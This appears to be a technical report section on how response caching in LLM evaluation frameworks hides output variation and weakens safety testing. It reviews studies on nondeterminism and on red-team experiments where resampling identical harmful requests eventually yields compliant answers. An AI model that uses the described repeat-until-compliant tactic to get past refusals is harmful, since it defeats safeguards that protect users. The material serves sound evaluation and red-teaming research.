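The same copying can occur in DSPy, in the newer version of AutoGen once a developer adds the cache, and in Inspect with `per_epoch=False`. The documented parts of Agno's cache key don't include a repeat number. According to its documentation, developers testing a feature often send the same query many times and normally don't need a new answer. That is reasonable for someone fixing a layout or a parser, but someone measuring a failure rate needs a new answer each time.

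promptfoo handles one form of repetition differently from another. Its `--repeat` option produces separate answers on the first evaluation. If the developer instead types the same evaluation command 50 times without that option, the first command fills the cache and the other 49 read from it.

Caching can also make attacks repetitive when the agent runs live. Scenario uses a model to play the user, and LangWatch notes that Scenario caches this simulated user's messages automatically when a developer turns caching on. The first message depends on the test description, which doesn't change between runs, so every run can begin with the same stored message. Later messages will vary only if the agent's replies do. A red-teamer who repeats the test to try several openings would therefore test just one. The developer has to disable caching for that test to restore the variation.

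### A second evaluation that replays the first

A repeat number in the cache key keeps repeats within an evaluation from reusing each other's answers, but it doesn't make a later evaluation independent of an earlier one. For example, a developer might run the refund test with 50 repeats in promptfoo on Monday and see no failures. The model generates all 50 answers, and promptfoo saves each one in the store for its repeat. If a colleague runs the same evaluation on the same machine on Tuesday to confirm the result, each repeat receives Monday's answer for that repeat, so the colleague also sees no failures.

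The two evaluations together contain only 50 fresh runs, so they support an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, not the 3% that 100 fresh runs would support. This mistake is harder to notice than a set of identical copies because the answers within each evaluation vary as fresh answers would. It becomes obvious only if someone compares the two evaluations or looks at the cache labels.

promptfoo did not always work this way. The change came in April 2026, when mldangelo-oai (2026), in *fix(cache): cache repeated evals by repeat index*, gave each repeat its own store. The title might suggest that repeats had previously been copies of one another, but the deleted code shows the opposite. The old version of promptfoo turned the cache off whenever the number of repeats was greater than one. Before the change, Monday's 50 repeats and Tuesday's 50 would all have been fresh.

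The new behaviour is intentional. In a trial with two repeats on OpenAI's service, mldangelo-oai found that the first evaluation returned distinct answers and the second "replayed the same rows with cached=true". An automated test in the same change runs a two-repeat evaluation twice and checks that the model connection generates two answers in total, not four. This saves money for developers rerunning an unchanged evaluation, but those who rerun it to gather more evidence now get the earlier answers again.

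promptfoo tells users to add `--no-cache` to `--repeat` when they want fresh calls every time. Anyone who wrote a testing script before April 2026 may not have needed that option then, and would need it after upgrading. The script would continue to work, and its first evaluation would be valid, so nothing would prompt the developer to change it.

According to a maintainer who reviewed the change, the first repeat uses the same store as an evaluation without repeats. If a developer tries the refund test once and then runs it with 50 repeats, the first repeat can reuse the answer from the earlier trial, leaving 49 new answers. Having one fewer new answer reduces precision only slightly, but reusing the old one can introduce bias if the developer ran the larger test because the trial had gone well.

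With caching on, Inspect also replays answers from earlier evaluations. Epoch 1 of the second evaluation matches epoch 1 of the first if the stored answer is less than a week old. LangChain describes an optional cache for its testing service, LangSmith, that reuses answers when a later experiment makes identical calls. *Caching System*, from Hugging Face's evaluation tool Lighteval, describes automatic caching for all built-in model types. Lighteval creates a new cache when the model's weights or settings change, which prevents many mismatches between models, but an unchanged rerun can still read the old predictions.

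Automated builds make this kind of replay more likely to go unnoticed. promptfoo suggests keeping the cache on disk for tests that run inside other testing programs. If the disk persists between builds, a nightly safety test could pass for two weeks on the answers it received the first night. The later runs would still test the developers' own code, but they would add no new evidence about the model.

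### An alias whose model has changed

Providers often offer a short model name, called an alias, that points to their latest version. With an alias in the cache key, an update can leave the cache unchanged:

1. On Monday, a developer tests the support agent on `gpt-5.5`, and the tool saves the answers under that name.
2. On Wednesday, the provider points `gpt-5.5` to a newer version. The deployed agent starts using it at once.
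3. On Thursday, the developer reruns the tests. The name in each request is the same, so the tool returns Monday's answers.

The test results now come from a model that the agent no longer uses. If the new version is more willing to pay forbidden refunds, the developer won't find out until the entries expire, which takes up to a week from Monday in Inspect and two weeks in promptfoo. Agno's entries never expire unless the developer sets a time limit, and DSPy documents limits on cache size but not on entry age.

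A partly matching test suite is even more confusing. Suppose that on Thursday the developer rewrites 20 of the 100 test prompts. The new model answers those 20 because they no longer match, while the other 80 answers come from the old model. The report shows one model name and an average over both models. If the 20 rewritten tests do worse, the developer may blame the new wording.

Inspect's documentation warns about aliases and recommends a full version name, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. When the developer switches to a later version, the name in the cache key changes and the tests call the model again. This works best if the deployed agent uses the full name too. If the agent follows the alias instead, the test results are accurate for a model that customers may no longer be using.

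Custom cache keys can produce the same mix-up without any action by the provider. A DSPy tutorial builds a key from the messages alone, then sends the same question to two OpenAI models in turn. The second call returns the first model's stored answer. The tutorial presents this as an example of how to customise the cache, and the code works as written. In a safety comparison, though, such a key would make the second model appear to have the first one's strengths and weaknesses.

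### A retry or a vote that gets the same answer again

Some agents ask the model the same question several times within one run. Suppose the support agent asks three times whether a refund complies with the policy and takes the majority answer, because each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. With an ordinary response cache, the model answers once and the second and third votes are copies, so the vote is always unanimous and is wrong 10% of the time.

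The same thing happens when the software retries a request after a bad answer. If 10% of the model's answers have an invalid format and the software allows three attempts, three fresh attempts all fail 0.1% of the time. With the cache, the second and third attempts return the same invalid answer as the first, so the run fails 10% of the time. In both examples, caching makes the agent look worse under test than it is in deployment. But it makes the agent look safer when the repeated calls come from an attacker looking for one harmful answer.

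The problem affects only identical requests. When the software adds an error message before retrying, the request changes and the model runs again. promptfoo also doesn't save error responses or empty responses, so temporary provider failures don't stay in the cache. It does save an answer that arrives normally but has the wrong content, because that still counts as a successful response.

DSPy had to deal with this because some of its components make several attempts. BestOfN runs part of a program up to *N* times and keeps the best result or the first that is good enough, and Refine adds feedback between attempts. Version 3.0.3 introduced `rollout_id`, a number that DSPy includes in the cache key but not in the request to the provider, so the cache treats the call as new and the model receives the same prompt. This gives developers much the same choice as the Mnimi tool in the previous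 section.

BestOfN and Refine now give every attempt a different `rollout_id` and set the temperature to 1. DSPy recommends the same combination to developers who want fresh answers elsewhere in their programs. It warns anyone who uses a `rollout_id` at temperature zero that the ID has no effect. The warning is too strong for hosted models, whose answers can vary at temperature zero, but it will alert developers who expect a wide range of answers.

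The change makes attempts independent within a run but not across runs. In DSPy's code, BestOfN numbers its attempts from 0 unless the developer chooses another starting point. Running the same program again on the same input therefore produces the same `rollout_id` numbers, and the cache returns the same attempts. To measure how often BestOfN fails, a developer has to turn the cache off or choose a new starting point for each run, far enough from the last one that the numbers don't overlap.

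Inspect's epoch number has a similar limit. It separates the first repeat of a test from the second, but an agent that asks the same question three times within one repeat sends three requests with the same cache key. Inspect lets developers add their own labels, called scopes, to the key, and its example labels a request as belonging to a red-team attacker. A developer could add the attempt number as a scope to keep the cache and still get three separate answers.

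Developers can also turn off the wrong cache. In Inspect, `--cache` controls the response cache, which stores the model's answers, and `--cache-prompt` controls the provider's prompt cache. A comment beside `--cache-prompt=false` in the guide reads "force caching off", but the option affects only the prompt cache, which doesn't reuse answers. A developer who used it to get independent votes would pay more for each new call and still receive stored answers wherever the response cache was on.

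## Measurements of how much model output varies without a cache

A response cache misleads a tester only when fresh runs would have turned out differently. Hosted models seldom respond in exactly the same way every time, even at the least random settings the service accepts. Wording varies more than conclusions, and averages over many prompts may hardly change. Most of the measurements below concern exam questions, document checks and office tasks. They show how much variation a cache can hide, but not how often that variation includes something harmful.

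### How identical requests get different answers

Sampling is usually the largest source of variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares responses to identical, repeated prompts from two small, older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, about 99% of the outputs from each model were distinct. At zero, the share fell to 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. At that setting the software always picks the most likely token, so the remaining differences come from arithmetic rather than sampling.

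A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. The support agent's score for escalating the case is 1.01, and its score for looking up the customer's order is the sum of 1.00 and four contributions of 0.004. If the computer starts with 1.00 and adds the contributions one at a time, rounding removes each one and the total stays at 1.00, so escalating scores higher. If it adds the four contributions together first, they come to 0.016 and the total rounds to 1.02, so looking up the order scores higher.

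- If the computer starts from 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. The other three contributions vanish in the same way. The lookup scores 1.00 and the agent escalates.
- If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.016. Adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02, and the agent looks up the order.

The same effect occurs in the binary arithmetic that real models use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 if the 1 comes before the second small number. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same total.

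*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces changes in the order in which a GPU adds numbers mainly to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals. The same request can therefore go through different arithmetic at a busy hour and a quiet one. The paper also showed that a common explanation, that parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. When the batch size stays the same, the operations that a model needs to produce an answer normally add their numbers in a fixed order, and a GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

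Prompt caches can add a little variation. The software often adds numbers in blocks, and some programs process stored tokens separately from new ones. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, 128 tokens processed together fill four blocks of 32, but 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones take five, which changes the order of the additions. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes another cause of variation on a privately run server. The serving program vLLM reserves working memory based on how much is free when it starts, so the batches can differ between sessions.

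These differences usually have no visible effect, because one token is far more probable than the rest. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In a case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the two configurations therefore chose different words. The chosen word becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the texts can diverge further. In an agent, the near tie could be between the names of two tools.

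### Which tokens the arithmetic can change

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured the shifts in probability directly. The researchers ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor. They ran each configuration 50 times alongside other prompts and compared token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% moved by as much as 5 points. Almost all the large shifts were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

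The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains the pattern. If a token's score changes by a small amount δ, its probability *p* changes by about

*p*(1 − *p*) × δ

For δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points and one of 2% by only 0.2 points. The shifts were similar in all four models and in four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. These models each fit on one GPU, and the researchers note that spreading a model over several GPUs could add more variation.

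Arithmetic noise therefore does little to reveal the rare failures that testing at temperature zero misses. For example, the support agent might start a forbidden refund when it picks a token with a 2% probability, while another token has a 90% probability. The noise is too small to make the 2% token the more likely one, so even 10,000 fresh runs at temperature zero would probably miss the failure.

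A test by Thinking Machines Lab shows how a near tie between possible next tokens can lead to many different answers. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split over Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City".

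At temperature zero, the split between the two answers depends on how often the arithmetic resolves the near tie each way, which in turn depends on the load on the server. The 8 in 1,000 figure is therefore not the model's probability of choosing "New York City". A failure rate measured this way on a quiet test server may not hold in a busy deployment.

### Answers that agree more than their wording

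Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. A model's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

The researchers measured how often all ten runs gave identical text, and how often they gave the same answer after software extracted it from the text. On a logic task, GPT-4o's text was identical on 37% of questions and its answer was the same on 99.6%. On college mathematics, its text was never identical, and its answer was the same on only half of the questions. Longer outputs varied more. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output became fully repeatable, which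 suggests that the serving software caused the variation.

GPT-4o got 88% of the mathematics questions right at least once in ten runs, but only 44% right every time. Its median accuracy was 69%. With a cache filled from one run, every repeat would score the same, near 69%, and testers would not see that the model got almost half of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

Laboratory and deployment hardware can differ too. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. At temperature zero in BF16, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, or fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about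 1 point, although more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere in their text. In FP32, only 2.2% diverged.

A developer can't avoid this variation just by choosing a batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. The two studies used different hardware setups and compared different things, so their results don't show whether larger or smaller batches are safer.

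Average scores can stay steady even when individual outputs vary. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, compares one run at temperature zero with the mean of three runs at the default temperature. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's average differed by 0.001 on grammar and 0.003 on translation. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which caching does the least harm to averages over many prompts. It does more harm when a developer wants to know whether one particular prompt ever fails.

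### Current hosted models

The best evidence on models now in use comes from Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. Each prompt contained a requirement, such as testing at least two meters, and public documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 such prompts five times a day on two days to seven commercial models, each available through two services, for a total of 14 deployments.

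Over the two days, 12 of the 14 changed their label on at least one prompt. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave different results within the first day.

| Model | Label changed: maker's own service / other cloud service | Cited passages changed: maker's own service / other cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 |
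| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In five runs of one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. A response cache would have kept only the answer from the first run.

Most of these models no longer let the customer turn off sampling. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it. Suzuki's figures therefore combine sampling with serving effects and don't separate them. The combined figure is more useful for judging what a cache hides, because a deployed agent faces both. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without a separate reasoning stage, and four of its labels still changed through Anthropic's own service.

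Suzuki reduced reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed it, and the number of prompts whose labels changed rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's service, the number rose from 14 to 42.

A zero in the table is weak evidence of stability, because five identical answers rule out only a change rate above 45% on a given prompt, by the bound from the section on probability. Answers can also change from one day to another. Within each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, but one or two labels, depending on the service, differed between the days, even though the model's name had not changed. A developer who tested on one day and cached the answers would not have seen the difference.

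### From single answers to agents

Small differences in a model's output can change the requests an agent sends later in a run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) includes a small check on a customer-service benchmark. Of 56 calls in live reruns on a hosted model, 52 no longer matched the original run's requests because the runs had already diverged. The other four sent identical requests with the same seed, and none returned the same text, though four calls are too few to estimate a rate. On a server that the researchers controlled, all 34 calls returned the same text.

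A cache produces the opposite pattern: by suppressing one early difference, it can suppress every difference that would have followed.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tests whether an agent reaches the same decision every time it runs on the same case, and whether it calls the same tools in the same order. The study analyses 2,957 runs on two sets of invented cases. In one set, the agent triages alerts about suspicious transactions. In the other, it fixes faulty data records, quarantines them or escalates them to a person.

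On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but made the same sequence of tool calls on only 26%. On 30% of cases, the runs used the same tools but in a different order or a different number of times, which may or may not matter. On the remaining 44%, the set of tools differed between runs.

One case involved a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that escalates the case to a person. A test that checks only the final decision would treat the three runs as identical. If company policy required a person to see such cases, the other two runs would have violated it.

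The reverse mismatch also occurred on three of the 50 transaction cases, where GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. Investigators who compare only tool names would miss these differences.

The percentages for hosted and local models are hard to compare because hosted models had three runs per case and local ones had eight, and more runs give more chances to see a difference. An agent that makes its usual decision 90% of the time is unanimous in about 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests. The local models also ran at temperature zero, while the Claude models ran at the provider's default. When the software couldn't read a decision, it recorded a fallback, which was "quarantine" on the data task, so some of the agreement may come from these fallbacks. The logs don't reliably record what the agent asked each tool, which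 could hide further differences. The Claude models in the study date from 2025.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran more trials under more uniform conditions. Four models each answered 200 research questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, using search tools over a fixed set of documents. On average, ten runs of one question produced 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Since the documents never changed, the variation came from the models.

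The step at which runs diverge affects how much variation partial caching hides. Llama's runs first took different actions at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. If a test stored Llama's first two steps and ran the rest live, every run would repeat the same second action, which would hide the first divergence on about half of the questions. The live steps might still vary, so the developer could easily miss the lost variation.

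Mehta's results also show the limits of repeating runs. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the agent's runs produced at most two different action sequences, against 41% to 65% where they produced four or more, so variation is a useful warning sign. But 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, and a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 2 points at most. The earlier example of three votes on a refund assumed independent errors, whereas these agents often repeated the same mistake. A cache hides little on such questions, because fresh runs would mostly have failed too.

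### Whether to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab regards numerical variation as a defect that engineers should fix, and its post rejects the "defeatism" of dismissing a little extra randomness as harmless in systems that are already random. The lab rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, to make them batch-invariant, so the arithmetic for each request follows the same order however many other requests the server is handling. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

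Batch invariance makes the model run more slowly. In the lab's test, 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another serving program adopted the method. In Suzuki's test a year later, batch invariance added 18% to the running time. That test also gives the clearest evidence about what causes the variation, because it changed only one setting on one server. With eight senders at once and batch invariance on, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B gave the same output every time for each prompt. With batch invariance off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5.

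Higher precision is another option, but according to Yuan and colleagues, running entirely in FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of deterministic output. They argue that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and that a system that always returns one answer per prompt hides the rest. In their view, a safety test that covers only one fixed output will underestimate rare, dangerous ones, which appear only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompt. They add that deterministic serving helps attackers, because an attack that works once will work every time.

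Joshi and colleagues' warning about rare outputs follows from the earlier probability calculations, but it applies to running at temperature zero and testing each prompt once, and batch invariance requires neither. A developer can serve the support agent deterministically at its normal temperature and give each of 100 runs a different seed, so that the runs sample the model's range of answers as ordinary fresh runs do. If run 37 pays a forbidden refund, the developer can reuse its seed to reproduce the model outputs, provided the tools also return the same results. The developer can then measure the distribution that Joshi and colleagues want to measure and still have the repeatability that they accept is valuable for debugging.

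The point about attackers is harder to answer. If a deployed agent always uses the same seed, a successful attack will work every time it is repeated. But repeating a failed attack won't help, so the attacker has to change the wording. Which effect is larger depends on how easily the attacker can find new wording that works, and neither side measures that.

### Why deterministic serving differs from a cache

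A deterministic server and a response cache can both return the same text 100 times, but the server computes it anew each time. If the provider points an alias at a new model, the next test on the server runs that model, while a cache may return the old model's answer. The server also processes any change to the agent's instructions, even a single word that a badly designed cache key would ignore.

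Suzuki's deterministic system gave the same output through restarts, interruptions and changes in the order of requests. But for 19 of 20 questions, the label depended on which device the question was about. Because repeated requests gave identical output, Suzuki could attribute any new difference to whatever had changed. That makes deterministic serving a good basis for regression tests, where a cache might hide the change that the developer wants to test.

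At temperature zero or with one fixed seed, 100 passes of the same test on a deterministic server count as one sample, just as 100 cached passes do, so the repeats add no evidence about failure rates.

The guarantee also holds only for a fixed setup. When Suzuki moved the whole system to a different GPU model, 34 of 776 labels changed, and a second machine with that GPU reproduced the new results exactly. Lowering the limit on how much prompt text the server processed at once changed the text of more than 100 outputs when eight requests ran together. A team could therefore test the support agent on one kind of GPU, see it refuse a forbidden refund every time, and deploy it on another where it pays the refund every time.

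Most teams that use commercial models can't choose batch invariance, which is available mainly to those who run open-weight models themselves. None of the 14 deployments in the October 2026 measurements was fully repeatable. Even with self-run models, Suzuki could not get batch invariance to work for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the three models tried.

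## Red-team experiments that repeat the same request

A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it the next time. Several teams have sent identical harmful requests many times to see how often the answer changes. Most tested small open-weight models that answered a single message without tools, so the evidence on agents is thinner.

### How often refusals change

The broadest of these experiments is in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026). Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent each one to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

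Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. Those figures combine answers from four temperatures, while a deployed agent normally runs at one. The last two columns below are therefore closer to the variation a cache would hide, although they use only five answers per request.

| Model | Requests with mixed labels, all 20 answers | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 |
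|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests had mixed labels. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. So on about one request in nine, the models complied fully in some answers but not in others.

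One request for harmful instructions drew 20 answers, of which 3 were refusals, 9 were partly helpful and 8 were fully compliant. If a cache stored one of these answers at random and returned it for every repeat, the tester would have a 60% chance of never seeing a fully compliant answer.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to get a compliant answer. The estimate covers only the 454 combinations of request and model, 13% of the total, in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. Among these, the median expected number of attempts was two, and 69% would produce a compliant answer within five. This selection favours requests with a higher chance of compliance. A request with a 1% chance would produce no compliant answer in 20 attempts about 82% of the time, so the estimate would exclude most such requests.

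### One answer compared with the majority

If fresh answers nearly always agree, storing only one of them loses little information. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen measured how often a single answer matched the majority label of five answers at the same temperature. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.

These figures are inflated because the single answer is one of the five that form the majority. The majority is also a poor reference for an attack that needs to work only once. If the model refuses four times and complies once, the majority label is "refuse" and four of the five single answers match it, yet an attacker who asks five times gets through. Larsen recommends three answers per prompt at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is reasonable for finding out whether a model usually refuses, but if the model fails 10% of the time,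 three fresh answers will show no failure 73% of the time.

The result at temperature zero still supports caching. Llama's text was identical across all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, and the verdict on a single answer differed from the usual verdict on only about one request in 75. If the deployed agent also runs at temperature zero, on similar serving software, caching reduces the coverage of a red-team test of this model only slightly, because fresh repeats would mostly return the same refusal.

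How much responses vary at temperature zero depends on the model. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times on only 17.6% of requests, and its labels changed almost twice as often as Llama's. Many current hosted models don't accept a temperature of zero. Even a near-deterministic model can refuse one wording of a request and comply with another, and deployed agents rarely see the exact wording used in a test. Testing more prompts addresses this, and caching can help pay for them.

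### Changes that come from the judge

A judge model can give different labels to identical answers. Larsen examined requests whose five answers at temperature zero matched character for character. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature zero therefore came from the judge alone. The number may be higher, because this check can't detect judge errors on answers that differ by even one character.

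Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of answers. When Larsen kept only those answers, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop doesn't isolate judge noise, because borderline answers are harder to judge and also more likely to reflect real variation in the model's answers.

Inconsistent verdicts from the judge can make it harder to notice that answers came from a cache. Suppose the cache stores the support agent's answer while the judge runs live. Fifty copies of one harmless answer may then receive 49 passes and one failure. The log lacks the all-or-nothing pattern that would reveal the cache, and the tester may mistake the judge's error for a rare failure by the agent. Caching the verdict along with the answer would prevent this, since identical answers would always receive the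 same label, though the label could still be wrong.

The consistency of the answers also varied with the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 about copyright, such as those asking for passages from protected works. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label for 89% of the copyright requests, 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen reports that copyright requests dominate the least stable group, and suggests that the models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

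The overall rate of 18% to 28% depends heavily on how many copyright requests the collection contains, so it is a poor estimate of how often a model responds inconsistently to requests on a topic such as weapons. A company whose agent handles refunds would need to measure the rate on the actions it forbids, where the boundary may be clearer or vaguer than in either group.

### Fifty requests answered a hundred times each

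*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) came closest to comparing one stored answer with many fresh ones. In one experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful AdvBench requests in their original wording, without a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse). They collected 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, the program they used to run the model.

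They graded the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B judged whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. One author also reviewed the answers informally.

| Grader | Requests with a success, one answer each | Requests with a success, 100 answers each |
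|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automated graders rated the model perfectly safe. A cache filled on that pass would have returned the same answers 100 times. A clean first pass is unsurprising when failures are rare. If 25 of the 50 requests each had a 2% chance of a harmful answer, one pass through the suite would produce no harmful answers about 60% of the time.

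The success rate measured by repeating requests depends on the grader. Keyword matching reached 100% partly by counting incoherent text as a success if it contained words from the request but no refusal. Every answer also gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise testing a grader on the whole procedure, including the step that picks one success out of many answers, rather than only on single answers.

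The two lowest figures are the most credible, because the manual review largely matched Qwen3-30B's judgements of which requests had succeeded. They still depend on one reviewer's judgement, one run of the experiment and a model from 2023. The rise from zero to roughly 40% or 50% is strong evidence that testing only one answer per request can miss many requests that would succeed if repeated, but it is little evidence of how many a test would miss with a current model.

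### Repetition as a rival to cleverer attacks

Repeating a request can work about as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2, which is far higher than normal. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, sending each unaltered prompt once succeeded for 31% of them. The best of the 17 methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

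The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Many of the prompts were also harmless, including a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. But the experiment points to a bias that an exact-match cache would introduce. An attack that changes the wording on each of 50 attempts would get 50 fresh answers because it never matches the cache, while the unaltered prompt would get one answer, repeated on every later attempt. The unaltered prompts would then have stayed near their single-answer rate, and the researchers would have credited the attack with gains that came from fresh sampling.

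### Temperature zero against eight samples

The strongest claim about hidden risk comes from Joshi and colleagues in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They compare how often an attack succeeds with one answer at temperature zero and how often it succeeds at least once in eight sampled answers. The rate rises from 60% to 75% for the small, older Phi-2, from 6% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3% to 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that testing at temperature zero hides a larger share of the risk in more capable models. The share is 20% for Phi-2 and 89% for the DeepSeek model.

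The table's caption attributes this pattern to "our simulations", and another table in the paper refers to "simulated values", so the percentages are safer to read as an illustration of the argument than as measurements. Even if they were measurements, they wouldn't show the hidden risk growing much. For the five models with the lowest rates at temperature zero, the gap between the two tests is almost constant, at 25 to 27 percentage points, and the hidden share rises because the visible part shrinks.

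The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of answers. A cache filled at the deployment temperature changes only the number of answers, so the relevant gap would be between one sampled answer and eight at that temperature. That gap could be smaller or larger than the one in the table.

### Repeated tests of agents

Repeated tests of agents in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) gave somewhat reassuring results. The benchmark has 155 safety cases that an agent carries out, with an automatic check on whether an attack succeeded. The researchers ran 60 of the cases three times under the same configuration, and the overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable. In 27 of the 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one across the three runs.

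That is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. The 60 cases cover 30 categories, an average of two each, so a change of one can halve or double a category's count. Two runs can also have equal totals but different successes, if the agent fails one case in the first run and another in the second. The study supports using a single run to estimate the benchmark's overall rate, but not to conclude that the agent is safe on a particular case.

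*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that agents completed some tasks on certain attempts and failed them on others. The spread of the success rate generally narrowed as the number of attempts grew, though how much it narrowed varied widely between benchmarks. This part of the study tested what agents can do, not what they refuse, but a full cache would have affected it in the same way, by making every later attempt match the first.

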